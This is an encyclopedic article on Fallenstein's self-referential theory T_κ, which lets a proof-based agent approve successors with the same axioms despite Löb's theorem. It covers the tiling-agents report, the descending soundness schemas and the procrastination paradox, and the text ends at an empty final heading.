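# Fallenstein's monster: a self-referential theory that lets an agent trust its successors' proofs

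## Why an agent that acts on proofs cannot trust a successor with the same axioms

Fallenstein's monster is a construction in mathematical logic that lets a reasoning system rely, in a limited way, on proofs made from its own axioms. It adds to an ordinary theory of arithmetic one constant, κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number. An artificial agent that acts only on what it can prove can use the enlarged theory to approve a successor with the same axioms, and that successor can approve another, without end. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 seems to forbid this.

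Benja Fallenstein posted the idea on the discussion site Less Wrong in August 2012, under the title *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*. In a talk, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI, had asked how an AI can replace itself with a better one that believes in as much mathematics as the original did. Fallenstein's first proof had an error, which a commenter's questions revealed. The next day Fallenstein sketched new axioms in a comment, the start of what became *How to cheat Löb's Theorem*. The full post followed on 22 August and, after one more correction, contained the axioms in their final form. Participants at a MIRI workshop in April 2013 adapted the idea, and Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published it as section 4.2 of their report *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying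 AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the approach "parametric polymorphism". The phrase goes back to Fallenstein's first post and is borrowed from programming-language theory, where a polymorphic function is one piece of code that works on many types of data. Fallenstein thought that a theory, too, might sit on several levels of a hierarchy at once. "Fallenstein's monster" is a nickname that appears in a comment by Nate Soares of MIRI on *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a Less Wrong post of May 2014 by the user Squark. Soares uses it for an unpolished write-up of a more powerful version that can express more complex goals. The nickname applies even more loosely to T_κ, the theory in the 2013 report.

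### The step the parent cannot take

No working AI decides everything by formal proof, and Yudkowsky did not suggest that one would. The June 2013 announcement of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* gives as the reason for studying such agents that risk accumulates as an AI rewrites itself. If each rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, a thousand rewrites carry a chance of about 63 percent. Proofs do not accumulate risk this way, because if the axioms are true, so is every conclusion proved from them, including the thousandth. Yudkowsky also compared studying these agents to studying chess. Knowing how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power does not give anyone a practical chess program, but a person who could not describe even the unlimited player would be confused about the game.

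An agent in the report takes an action only after finding a proof that the action leads either to its goal, G, or to the null outcome ∅, the harmless default that results when the agent does nothing. The proof must be in a base theory T, which is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers.

One thing the parent, A1, can do is build a successor, A0, with the same goal, rule and axioms, and perhaps with more memory and a faster processor. Building A0 is an action like any other, so A1 needs a proof in T that it leads to G or ∅. By reading A0's design, A1 gets most of the way:

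1. If A0 does nothing, the outcome is ∅.
2. If A0 performs some action b, then A0 has found a proof in T that b leads to G or ∅. In symbols: □_T⌈b → (G ∨ ∅)⌉, where □_T⌈φ⌉ is the arithmetical statement that a proof of φ from the axioms of T exists.
3. So b really does lead to G or ∅: b → (G ∨ ∅).

The problem is in line 3, where the box disappears. A1 hasn't seen A0's proof and has only established that there will be one. To conclude that what A0 proves is true, A1 needs the conditional "if T proves φ, then φ" for every φ that A0 might prove. The set of these conditionals, one for each formula, is the soundness schema for T. People in this field say that one theory trusts another when it contains the other's soundness schema, so A1 needs T to trust itself.

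A1 could get round this by checking A0's possible actions one at a time. If T proves an action safe, A1 can find the proof and does not need to trust A0. But then A1 must foresee what A0 will do, which violates the requirement that agents manage without such foresight. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this requirement the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. In the comments under *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1*, Yudkowsky stated it as a rule that the successor's actions and sensor readings should appear only inside quantifiers, in statements about all actions, and never as named cases. The argument for this rule is that a parent that works case by case needs room for every combination of sensor reading, action and state of the world. It can therefore in general only check a successor logarithmically smaller than itself, which defeats the purpose of building one.

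### Löb's theorem

By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. So T cannot prove this conditional for any statement φ that it cannot settle, even though the conditional only rules out T being mistaken about φ.

The proof is short. Write □φ for □_T⌈φ⌉. Three facts about provability do the work, here under the names that logicians give them:

- Necessitation: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
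- Axiom K: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- Axiom 4: T proves □φ → □□φ.

Gödel's method for building self-referential sentences produces a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ (□L → φ). L means roughly "if this sentence is provable, then φ". The argument in T then goes as follows.

1. L → (□L → φ), from the definition of L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)), by necessitation.
3. □L → □(□L → φ), by axiom K.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ), by axiom K again.
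5. □L → □□L, by axiom 4.
6. □L → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.

Nothing so far depends on any assumption about φ. Suppose next that T proves □φ → φ.

7. □L → φ, from line 6 and the assumption.
8. L, because line 7 is what L is equivalent to.
9. □L, by necessitation.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

When φ is the contradiction 0 = 1, the conditional "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "T does not prove 0 = 1", which means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T proves this conditional only if T proves 0 = 1, so a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. According to the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, it holds for every sufficiently strong mathematical theory.

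A1 faces a worse problem than a missing consistency proof. Suppose T did prove, for every action b, that A0's proof of b's safety implies b's safety. Löb's theorem applies to each b separately, so T would prove every b safe, including any that are disastrous. A1 can therefore take line 3 in general only if T already proves every action on the list safe, which would make A0's search for proofs pointless. A theory also can't safely adopt this schema about its own proofs as an axiom. Fallenstein's *How to cheat Löb's Theorem* defines a theory called BAD, which is PA plus the axiom, for each statement C, that if BAD proves C then C. BAD satisfies the hypothesis of Löb's theorem for every C, so it proves every statement.

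The difficulty also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces it to combining necessitation, axiom K and axiom 4 with self-referential sentences, and shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief, including S4, S5 and KD45, become inconsistent in the same way. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy are based on one of these logics.

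### Stronger parents run out

Löb's theorem still allows an agent to trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T+1 be T together with the soundness schema for T, let T+2 be T+1 together with the soundness schema for T+1, and so on. If T is true of the natural numbers, so is every theory in the series. A parent that uses T+1 can approve a successor that uses T, because T+1 includes the axiom "if T proves φ, then φ" for each sentence φ.

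Fallenstein's first post uses a game as an example. Professor Quirrell, a character borrowed from Harry Potter, shows a player a computer program. The player can take the winnings and stop, double the score and continue, or self-destruct. If the player doubles, the program it was shown becomes the next player, and Quirrell shows it another program. A sensible player doubles only if neither the program it is shown nor any later program in the chain will self-destruct. Fallenstein's candidate player, AI(n), searches an enormous but finite list of theorems of PA+n for the statement that the program is safe in this sense. It doubles if it finds the statement and takes the winnings if it does not.

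If Quirrell offers AI(7) the program AI(6), PA+7 can prove the offer safe. AI(6) accepts only programs that PA+6 proves safe, and what PA+6 proves is true, so AI(6) accepts only safe programs. AI(7) therefore doubles. If Quirrell instead offers AI(7) a copy of itself, the same argument would need "what PA+7 proves is true", which PA+7 lacks, so AI(7) takes the winnings. Even if Quirrell offers AI(6), AI(5), AI(4) and so on in turn, there can be only seven hand-overs. The last program, AI(0), works in plain PA and cannot use this reasoning to show that another program of its own kind is safe. Yudkowsky compared this limited supply of trust to a telomere, the cap on a chromosome that shortens each time the cell divides.

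The series of successors still ends if it starts from an infinite level. Let T+ω contain the soundness schema for every T+n with n finite. An agent that uses T+ω can give its successor T+n for any finite n, even 10^100, but it has to pick a particular n, and the number then falls with each later successor as before. Larger infinite ordinals (the numbers that extend counting beyond the finite) only postpone the end. Ordinals are well-ordered, so every strictly descending sequence of them ends after finitely many steps.

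A countdown from 10^100 allows plenty of rewrites, but the agent also loses theorems at each step. The hydra game gives an example. A player cuts heads off a branching tree, the tree grows new ones, and the player always wins eventually, whatever the strategy. For each particular height of tree, PA proves that every strategy wins, but it does not prove the single statement that covers all heights. PA+1 does, because PA can verify that it has a proof for each height, and the soundness schema (which covers formulas with a variable in them) lets PA+1 conclude from this that every strategy wins at every height. A successor one level down can no longer prove some theorems of this sort. It is also unsatisfying for an agent to consider its own way of reasoning good enough to act on but not good enough to pass on.

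### An endless list, and other repairs that fail

One might try to avoid the bottom of the series by using an infinite list of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each containing T plus the soundness schema for the next theory. No theory refers to itself. An agent that uses T₀ can trust and build a successor that uses T₁, which can do the same with T₂, and so on without end.

The theories in the list are still inconsistent. T₁ is related to T₂ exactly as T₀ is to T₁, so adding one to every index in a T₀ proof turns it into a T₁ proof. T₀ can prove that this works, so for any φ that does not mention the indices, T₀ proves that if φ is provable in T₀, it is provable in T₁. T₀ also proves, from its own axioms, that if φ is provable in T₁, then φ. Together, these give a proof in T₀ of "if T₀ proves φ, then φ". This is self-trust, and by Löb's theorem T₀ then proves φ, even when φ is 0 = 1. The shift depends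 on a single rule generating the whole list, but a program could not use the list without such a rule. Herreshoff later found a way to block the shift by putting a condition on each axiom, though this has a drawback.

Loosening the agent's rule for action does not help either. Suppose an agent accepts any action with property ψ, where an action has ψ if it is safe or if T proves that it has ψ. This rule permits every action, though it seems to require safety at some depth of proof. "If T proves ψ, then ψ" follows from the definition, so by Löb's theorem T proves that every action has ψ. Or suppose the agent acts when, for some number k, T proves that T proves that T proves, k times over, that the action is safe. A1 can then establish that A0 has proved that such a k exists. To get a k for itself, A1 would have to infer from A0's proof that the k exists, which is line 3 again.

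### What a solution would have to deliver

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff set out four goals, and their report takes its title from one of them, indefinitely tiling trust. An agent should be able to approve a successor with the same theory and the same rule, which can approve another in turn, and so on indefinitely with no loss along the way.

Reflectively coherent quantified belief concerns cases like the hydra. An agent that uses PA can establish that it would prove the claim for each height, but it still does not believe the claim for all heights. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff would like an agent to believe a general claim when it knows that it would believe every instance. Reflective trust is the same confidence applied to the agent's own theory, so that the agent can treat what the theory proves as true when it reasons about itself.

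The demand for naturalistic trust shaped the search most. A successor is a physical object made of transistors, and an agent that is part of the world should be able to trust it using the kind of reasoning it applies to other objects. This requirement counts against a shortcut that Wei Dai, another Less Wrong contributor, proposed for Quirrell's game within days of Fallenstein's post. Wei Dai's program uses quining to refer to its own source code. It accepts a new program given a proof that the new program never self-destructs and never accepts anything that Wei Dai's program would reject. A copy of Wei Dai's program passes trivially, without any soundness schema.

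Yudkowsky replied that every quining approach he and Herreshoff had considered distinguished "modify self" from "do something in the environment". Such an agent would trust a rewrite of its own code but distrust an identical machine it had built from parts. He also objected that a parent which knows its successor's exact strategy in advance cannot have a successor smarter than itself. This second objection looks weaker, because a commenter described a version of the game in which quining still worked even though the first program could not compute what most of its successors would do, since programs arrived encrypted and the time limits grew each round.

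Fallenstein tentatively objected that a parent that wants a successor better than itself should not have to insist that the successor do only what the parent would have done.

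## How the theory with an unknown number κ works

Fallenstein addresses the obstacle by letting the parent believe a slightly weaker version of whatever its successor proves. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* compares a theory that sits on several levels at once to the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. In a simple type system, no function can take itself as input, because a function always has a higher type than its input. A polymorphic system lets the identity function take itself as input, because both copies are the same code but the outer copy has a higher type than the inner one.

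The axioms in that first post still mentioned the levels. For each formula φ of ordinary arithmetic, they included "if PA+κ proves φ, then φ". The final version drops the levels, and its axioms are about proofs in the theory itself.

### The axioms

Take a base theory T whose axioms are all true of the ordinary natural numbers, and add a constant κ to its language. Nothing in T fixes which number κ is. The theory T_κ consists of T and one new axiom for each formula φ(x) with at most one free variable:

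κ > 0 → ∀x (□_κ⌈φ(x)⌉ → φ⁻(x))

Here □_κ stands for provability in T_κ, and φ⁻ is φ with κ−1 in place of every κ. The formula means that, for any x, if κ is greater than zero and T_κ proves φ(x), then φ(x) holds with κ−1 in place of κ.

The axiom applies only if κ > 0. T_κ cannot prove this condition, so an agent can use the axiom only in an argument that also covers the case κ = 0.

The axioms of T_κ refer to T_κ itself. This is legitimate, though it looks circular, because Gödel's method lets a theory's axioms refer to the complete list of those axioms. The same method produced the sentence L in the proof of Löb's theorem. The inconsistent theory BAD also refers to itself this way, so self-reference alone does not determine whether such a theory is safe.

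The substitution replaces κ where φ uses it, but not where φ only quotes it. For example, the statement "T_κ proves that κ ≤ 3" refers to the formula "κ ≤ 3" by its code number, which is written as a long numeral, so there is no κ to replace. Fallenstein admitted to a commenter that unclear notation for quoting had led to the error in the first proof.

One reader of *How to cheat Löb's Theorem* asked why replacing κ with 15 throughout would not produce the axioms of BAD, since "15 > 0" is trivially true and so the guard has no effect. The result would indeed contain "if T_κ proves C, then C" for every C that does not mention κ, but it is a new theory whose axioms are about T_κ. It can prove T_κ consistent without contradiction, just as T+1 can prove T consistent. Adding the axiom "κ = 12" to T_κ has the same effect.

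### Why Löb's theorem does not apply

Löb's theorem requires a proof of "if T_κ proves φ, then φ", with the same φ in both places. Suppose φ is "κ ≤ 3". Then φ⁻ is "κ−1 ≤ 3", which is equivalent to "κ ≤ 4", so the axiom yields only "if T_κ proves κ ≤ 3, then κ ≤ 4". The guard makes no difference, because κ ≤ 4 also holds when κ is zero. To apply Löb's theorem, one would have to derive κ ≤ 3 from κ ≤ 4, but T_κ does not rule out that κ is 4.

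This defence fails for statements that do not contain κ, because the substitution does not change them. Herreshoff noticed the problem while reading an earlier version and used "0 = 1" as the test case. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) point out in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that the instance of an ordinary soundness schema for "0 = 1" is equivalent to the theory's consistency. In T_κ, the instance has the added condition κ > 0. T_κ therefore proves "if κ > 0, then T_κ is consistent", and it would prove its own consistency if it could also prove κ > 0. It cannot prove κ > 0, because the axioms are also true when κ is zero.

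Both changes to the schema are necessary. Without the guard, the axiom for "0 = 1" would be "if the theory proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem the theory would prove 0 = 1. Without the substitution, the axiom for "κ = 0" would be "if κ > 0 and the theory proves κ = 0, then κ = 0". Since κ is either zero or greater than zero, this simplifies to "if the theory proves κ = 0, then κ = 0", and by Löb's theorem the theory would prove κ = 0. Proving κ = 0 is not a contradiction, but it would make the guard provably false, so no agent could ever use the new axioms.

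Another commenter tried to make Löb's theorem apply again by adding one to κ before the axiom subtracts it. Let φ⁺ be φ with κ+1 in place of κ. The axiom for φ⁺ is that if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ⁺, then φ. If every proof of φ could be turned into a proof of φ⁺, T_κ would prove, for every φ, that if κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ, then φ. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove κ = 0. A shift of this kind ruins the endless list of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, and so on.

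The shift fails in T_κ. For example, T_κ proves "if κ > 0, then T_κ is consistent". Replacing κ with κ+1 gives "if κ+1 > 0, then T_κ is consistent". Since κ+1 > 0 is true for every number κ, T_κ could prove this statement only if it could also prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it cannot do so unless it is inconsistent.

### Why T_κ is true whatever number κ is

If T is consistent, then so is T_κ. Replacing every κ in a T_κ proof with 0 makes each new axiom begin "if 0 > 0", so T can prove it, and the whole becomes a proof in T. A T_κ proof of 0 = 1 would therefore give a T proof of 0 = 1. The same replacement shows that T can prove every statement without κ that T_κ can prove.

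Agents need more than this, because a consistent theory can still have false theorems, and the new axioms are useless when κ is read as zero. We say that T_κ is "true at n" if all its axioms are true of the ordinary numbers when κ stands for n. Fallenstein proved the stronger result, by induction on n, that T_κ is true at every natural number n.

At n = 0 the guard is false, so every new axiom holds trivially, and the axioms of T are true by assumption.

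For the step from n to n+1, we assume that T_κ is true at n. We first consider the axiom for a φ with no free variables. The guard is true at n+1, so we only need to show that if T_κ proves φ, then φ⁻ is true at n+1. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff divide the argument into three lemmas.

1. *Provability does not depend on κ.* The formula □_κ⌈φ⌉ contains no κ outside quotation, so if it is true at n+1, it is true at every other value too. It is a statement about the ordinary numbers. If it is true, some ordinary number encodes a proof of φ, and anyone could in principle decode that number and read the proof.
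2. *What T_κ proves is true at n.* By assumption all the axioms are true at n, and the rules of logic lead from true statements only to true ones. So φ is true at n.
3. *If φ is true at n, then φ⁻ is true at n+1.* When κ stands for n+1, κ−1 is n. The formula φ⁻ at n+1 thus has the same content as φ at n.

So the new axiom is true at n+1. If the formula has a free variable x, the axiom covers every number x. Since every ordinary number has a numeral, one can replace x with each of the numerals 0, 1, 2 and so on, and apply the three lemmas to each instance.

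The proof relies twice on the standard model, the ordinary natural numbers. A nonstandard model also contains infinitely large "numbers". Some of these may satisfy the formula for "encodes a proof of φ" when no real proof exists, which would break the first lemma. Numerals also don't name these infinite numbers, so checking the numerals would not cover every x.

T_κ cannot carry out this argument about itself, or it would prove its own consistency. The obstacle is the phrase "true at n", which Fallenstein notes belongs only to the language used to discuss the theory, because the language of arithmetic cannot define truth for all its own sentences.

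Since T_κ is true at every n, it can't prove κ > 0, κ ≠ 7, κ ≤ 3 or anything else that would exclude a value. A comment under *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* says that an agent using the original theory never "discovers" anything about κ.

### How the parent approves the successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff change the agents' rule so that it fits the weakened schema. The goal must now be one that can fail at a definite time, such as avoiding a disaster, and time passes in ticks. An action is safe until tick s if no disaster happens up to and including s after the agent performs it. This covers whatever the action sets in motion, including the behaviour of any machine the agent builds. At tick t, an agent performs an action only after finding a proof in T_κ that the action is safe until t+κ.

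Suppose that at tick 10 the parent, A1, is considering whether to build A0, which uses the same theory and rule and can act at tick 11 at the earliest. Suppose also that κ is 3, although neither agent can know this. A1 needs to establish that building A0 is safe until tick 13. If A0 acts at tick 11, it will have found a proof that its action is safe until tick 14. Because the axiom replaces κ with κ−1, A1 may conclude only that the action is safe until tick 13, which is all it needs. If A0 waits until tick 12, it will have a proof of safety until tick 15, and A1 may conclude safety until tick 14, one tick longer than it needs.

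In general the argument, all of it inside T_κ, runs as follows.

1. If A0 never acts, the outcome is ∅, which is safe at every tick.
2. If A0 performs an action b at some tick u, then T_κ proves that b is safe until u+κ. A1 knows this from A0's design.
3. If κ > 0, then b is safe until u+κ−1, by the new axiom.
4. A0 acts later than A1, so u is at least 11, and u+κ−1 is at least 10+κ.
5. So if κ > 0, building A0 is safe until 10+κ.

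The case κ = 0 needs a separate argument because the axiom doesn't help there. A1 then has to show only that building A0 is safe until tick 10, when it builds A0. Since A0 can't act before tick 11, A1 only has to check that the construction causes no disaster, which doesn't require trusting A0. T_κ proves that κ is either zero or greater than zero, so the two cases together give A1 the proof its rule requires, that building A0 is safe until 10+κ, and A1 builds A0.

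In line 3, A1 removes the box around A0's conclusion, which it could not do in plain T. This step loses one tick, but the delay between building A0 and A0's first action makes up for it. The schema needs a free variable because A1 does not know which action A0 will choose or when, so one axiom must cover every combination. A single number x can encode both b and u, which lets A1 reason about all actions at once without predicting A0's choice, as the Vingean principle requires.

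Every agent in the chain uses the same κ, so κ does not count down as the chain grows. The value κ−1 occurs only in what one agent concludes from another's proof. In the example, A0 demands safety until tick 14 for an action at tick 11, and a third agent acting at tick 12 would demand it until tick 15. A0 can approve a copy of itself by repeating A1's argument with later ticks.

### From κ steps to any number of steps

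A1 has proved only that building A0 is safe until tick 10+κ. If κ were 3, the guarantee would cover just three ticks. People studying the agents from outside can conclude more, because they know that T_κ is true whichever number κ stands for, and so is the sentence A1 proved. If they set κ to a million, building A0 is safe until tick 1,000,010. A1 behaves the same way whatever value they choose, since its program searches for a string of symbols and never looks up κ. For every tick, some value of κ gives a guarantee that covers it, so no disaster ever happens. The argument assumes that T is true, including whatever it contains about the machines and their surroundings.

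Logicians often prove something about an arbitrary constant and then conclude that it holds for all numbers. This is valid only if the constant does not occur in the axioms. A1 cannot generalise from κ in this way because κ occurs in the axioms of T_κ.

Fallenstein first worked out the argument for Professor Quirrell's game, where each step is a hand-over from one program to the next. A program is safe for n steps if no chain of at most n moves that starts with it ends in self-destruction. Fallenstein's player follows the same rule as AI(n), except that it searches the first 3^^^3 theorems of T_κ for the statement that the program on offer is safe for κ steps. The number 3^^^3 is finite but far too large to write out.

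If Quirrell offers this player a copy of itself, the player can reason that the copy will never choose to self-destruct, and that it will double only on a program that T_κ proves safe for κ steps. If κ > 0, such a program really is safe for κ−1 steps. The copy's own move adds one step, so the copy is safe for κ steps. If κ = 0, there is nothing to check, because no chain has at most zero moves. The player therefore doubles, whereas AI(7) refused a copy of itself.

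The proof is short enough to appear early in the search because it never simulates the copy. It also does not depend on how many theorems the copy examines. In the first post, Fallenstein made the same point about the earlier theory, whose player would also accept a version of itself that searched 4^^^^4 theorems. A parent of this kind can approve a successor with far more computing power than it has, which the case-by-case method could not do.

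The game is a weak test, though, because Wei Dai's quining program also passes it. Wei Dai asked Fallenstein by email for a problem that parametric polymorphism could solve and quining could not. Fallenstein had no example yet, and suspected that one version of the quining idea might be the same trick in a clearer form.

### What Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claim for it

The 2013 report makes three main claims for the construction. First, trust tiles indefinitely, meaning that each agent can approve the next and the chain never has to stop. Second, the agents' theories are syntactically identical. They have the same axioms symbol for symbol, whereas each agent in Herreshoff's repaired list of theories uses a different theory. Third, T_κ has a standard model and proves nothing false about the ordinary numbers, whatever the value of κ. Herreshoff's theories have only nonstandard models, so they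 prove something false about the ordinary numbers.

Nik Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes the report's two constructions as infinite sequences of agents that act independently. Weaver says that each agent can give a provable justification for activating the next, and that no agent's deductive power falls below a level fixed at the start.

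Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer T_κ as a proof that such a chain is possible, not as a design for a real agent's beliefs, where it is unclear what κ would stand for. Fallenstein was just as cautious in 2012, writing in *How to cheat Löb's Theorem* that the result did not solve the whole problem but suggested a place worth looking.

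## What the construction gives up

An agent that uses T_κ treats κ as one definite number, possibly zero, and can never learn more about it. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* records an informal name for κ, "the number of ineffable mystery". Only the designers know that the axioms are true no matter which number κ stands for.

T_κ proves its own consistency only on the condition that κ > 0. If κ is zero, then for all the agent knows, its successor uses an inconsistent theory, which can prove any action safe. Soares wrote in a comment under the same post that these agents think they might be inconsistent after step κ but don't mind, because they don't care about the world after that step.

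T_κ is in fact consistent, and the worry does not change what the agent does, but the agent and its designers have different reasons for the same action. The designers want there never to be a disaster, while the agent's rule requires safety only until t+κ. If the rule required safety at all times, the agent could not approve its successor by this argument, because the axiom does not cover the case κ = 0.

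T_κ clearly achieves indefinite tiling, one of the four aims in the 2013 report. It also does well on naturalistic trust, because the axiom covers every proof in T_κ, whatever machine finds it. The agent can therefore treat a rewrite of itself the same way as a machine built from parts. T_κ achieves reflective trust only in the weakened form, with the guard and with κ−1 in place of κ.

The hydra game shows that T_κ only partly achieves the remaining aim, quantified belief. Let T be PA. T_κ proves that, for each height of tree, it has a proof that every strategy wins. The new axiom then gives "if κ > 0, every strategy wins at every height". T_κ cannot prove this hydra theorem without the condition, because PA cannot prove it and T_κ proves no statement without κ that PA does not. This limits an agent that acts by the κ rule only slightly, because the agent can use the full theorem if κ > 0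 and has to check only the current tick if κ = 0.

### Whether the chain loses mathematical strength

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff argued that the agents lose no mathematical strength along the chain, because they all use the same axioms. Fallenstein qualified this later the same year in a note from a December workshop, "Decreasing mathematical strength in one formalization of parametric polymorphism", which is listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013). Squark later wrote that a variant of the theory, unlike the original, does not "lose proof strength".

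It is easier to see how identical axioms could go with a loss of strength once one knows where T_κ keeps its strength. Take φ to be "κ = 0". The axiom becomes

κ > 0 → (□_κ⌈κ = 0⌉ → κ−1 = 0)

If κ > 1, then κ−1 is not zero, so T_κ does not prove κ = 0, and adding the axiom κ > 0 leaves it consistent. So T_κ with κ > 1 proves the consistency of T_κ with κ > 0, and likewise T_κ with κ > 2 proves the consistency of T_κ with κ > 1. Each larger lower bound on κ makes the theory stronger. T_κ with κ > 0 contains everything in T+1, T_κ with κ > 1 contains everything in T+2, and so on. *Relating Modal Polymorphism to PA with soundness* (IAFF-User-169, 2015) compares theories of this kind with PA plus layers of soundness.

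Suppose A0 proves "if κ > 3, then C", where C is a statement without κ. A parent that can read the proof can check it and accept the same statement. A parent that knows only that A0 will have such a proof must use the axiom, and gets "if κ > 4, then C". If that parent's own parent knows only that a proof of this second statement will exist, it gets "if κ > 5, then C". So an agent must weaken the conclusions of its remote descendants more than those of its immediate successor, even though they all have the same theorems.

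If designers tried to strengthen the agents by adding the axiom κ > 7, a parent could no longer approve a copy of itself by the usual argument, because it would need κ > 8 to use what the copy proves. It could still approve a successor with the axiom κ > 6, which could approve one with κ > 5, but this would bring back the declining sequence T+7, T+6, T+5. The agents can keep identical axioms only if they assume nothing about κ, and then they prove no more than T does about anything except κ. The chain avoids a decline in strength largely because its first agent is already at the lowest level. Designers who want stronger agents can choose a stronger T, such as a standard set theory, and every agent in the chain then keeps all of it.

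### Full trust in theories that are false

Herreshoff's alternative, the descending soundness schemas, needs no κ and does not weaken the successor's conclusions. It repairs the endless list T₀, T₁, T₂, … by putting a condition on each axiom. T_n consists of PA and, for each formula φ(x), the axiom

n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF → ∀x (□_{n+1}⌈φ(x)⌉ → φ(x))

Here □_{n+1} stands for provability in T_{n+1}, and ZF is Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, which is far stronger than PA. Will Sawin and Fallenstein proved that exactly one sequence of theories fits the definition, which looks circular because each theory's axioms refer to the next theory and there is no last one. Stiennon (2013) wrote up the result in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*.

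For any particular n, T_n can prove by computation whether n encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF. If ZF is consistent, n never does, so T_n trusts T_{n+1} completely. But PA cannot prove that no n encodes such a proof, since that would amount to proving that ZF is consistent. The shift that made the unconditional list inconsistent needs a general statement of this kind.

The logician Albert Visser used the same condition in a very similar construction, which *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) reproduces. The proof that the theories are consistent runs as follows.

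1. Work in ZF, and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in ZF.
2. The condition fails at n, so T_n proves only what PA proves. T_{n−1} is then PA plus the soundness schema for PA, which is PA+1. Going back to the start of the list, T₀ is PA+n.
3. ZF proves that PA+n is consistent for every n. So ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent", or, the other way round, "if T₀ is inconsistent, ZF is consistent".
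4. Now leave ZF, and suppose that T₀ really were inconsistent. ZF could verify the contradiction and would thereby prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, ZF would be inconsistent.

So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. The other theories are also consistent, because T₀ proves everything that they prove.

The drawback is that T₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent. To see why, add the axiom "ZF is consistent" to every theory in the list to get T₀*, T₁*, and so on. T₀ contains "if T₁ proves that ZF is inconsistent, then ZF is inconsistent". Since T₀* also contains the axiom that ZF is consistent, it proves that T₁ does not prove ZF inconsistent, which means that T₁* is consistent. In the same way, each enlarged theory proves the next one consistent. Each also proves that every theory in the list does this, because the consistency of ZF guarantees that every check succeeds.

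Łełyk and Walsh cite a theorem of Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay that if a program can generate a list of consistent theories extending PA, then PA cannot prove the general statement that each of them proves the next one consistent. The same reasoning works with PA plus "ZF is consistent" in place of PA. Adding "ZF is consistent" to T₀ and the rest therefore makes them inconsistent, so they all prove that ZF is inconsistent.

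T₀ thus proves that some number encodes a contradiction in ZF, and also proves for each ordinary number 0, 1, 2 and so on that it does not encode one. If ZF is consistent, only a nonstandard model can satisfy all these theorems. An agent that uses T₀ can fully trust its successor's proofs, but it has a false belief about arithmetic and expects the chain of trust to fail at some point.

### The button that no agent presses

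False beliefs of this kind can affect what an agent does. In what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox, an agent's goal is that a certain button get pressed, no matter when. At each tick it can press the button or do nothing. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next tick it will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. At every later tick it is in the same position and waits again, so it never presses the button.

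A formal version works for any list of theories T_n in which each proves the full soundness of the next. The agent at tick n uses T_n and presses exactly when T_{n+1} does not prove that some later agent presses.

1. T_n proves that either agent n presses or T_{n+1} proves that a later agent does. In the second case a later agent does press, since T_n trusts T_{n+1}. So T_n proves that some agent presses at tick n or later.
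2. The same argument in T_{n+1} proves that some agent presses at tick n+1 or later.
3. Agent n therefore waits. Since this holds for every n, no agent ever presses, and every theory in the list has proved something false.

This proves a theorem of Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong: if each theory in an infinite series proves the full soundness of the next, all of them have only nonstandard models. The theorem requires that a formula of arithmetic define the series. Otherwise the language of arithmetic could not express "the theory after T_n" for an arbitrary n, and the rule for pressing could not be stated in it. Any series an AI could generate meets this condition, because a formula can define any list that a program can generate.

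Fallenstein's *Naturalistic trust among AIs* (2013) gives the same example with people. A mathematician claims to have proved a theorem by relying on the fact that their thesis advisor proved it. The advisor's proof relied on their own advisor's in the same way, and so on through infinitely many generations, none of which proved the theorem directly. This can't happen in PA, because each advisor would have to use a weaker system than their student.

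Fallenstein and Soares therefore see some benefit in the Löbian obstacle. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. They think any solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

T_κ does not prove its own full soundness, so it avoids the procrastination paradox and is not a counterexample to the theorem. If the agents in the formal version all use T_κ, the first line yields only "if κ > 0, some agent presses at tick n or later". This implies nothing for κ = 0, so the argument stops. Because T_κ is true, a later agent does press whenever T_κ proves that one will.

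Because of the same gap, the agent cannot use this reasoning to delegate an open-ended task, such as pressing the button at some point. It can, however, delegate a task with a deadline. Suppose that leaving the button unpressed at tick 100 is a disaster, and that the agent at each tick t presses unless it can prove that waiting is safe until t+κ. At tick 98 the agent can prove this, because the agent at tick 99 will either press or have a proof of its own. At tick 99 the agent cannot prove it if κ is at least 1, because waiting would lead to disaster at tick 100, so it presses.

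The guarantee that nothing bad happens by any given tick does not ensure that the agents ever achieve anything. A chain in which every agent builds a copy of itself and does nothing else would satisfy it.

### A sound series with narrower trust

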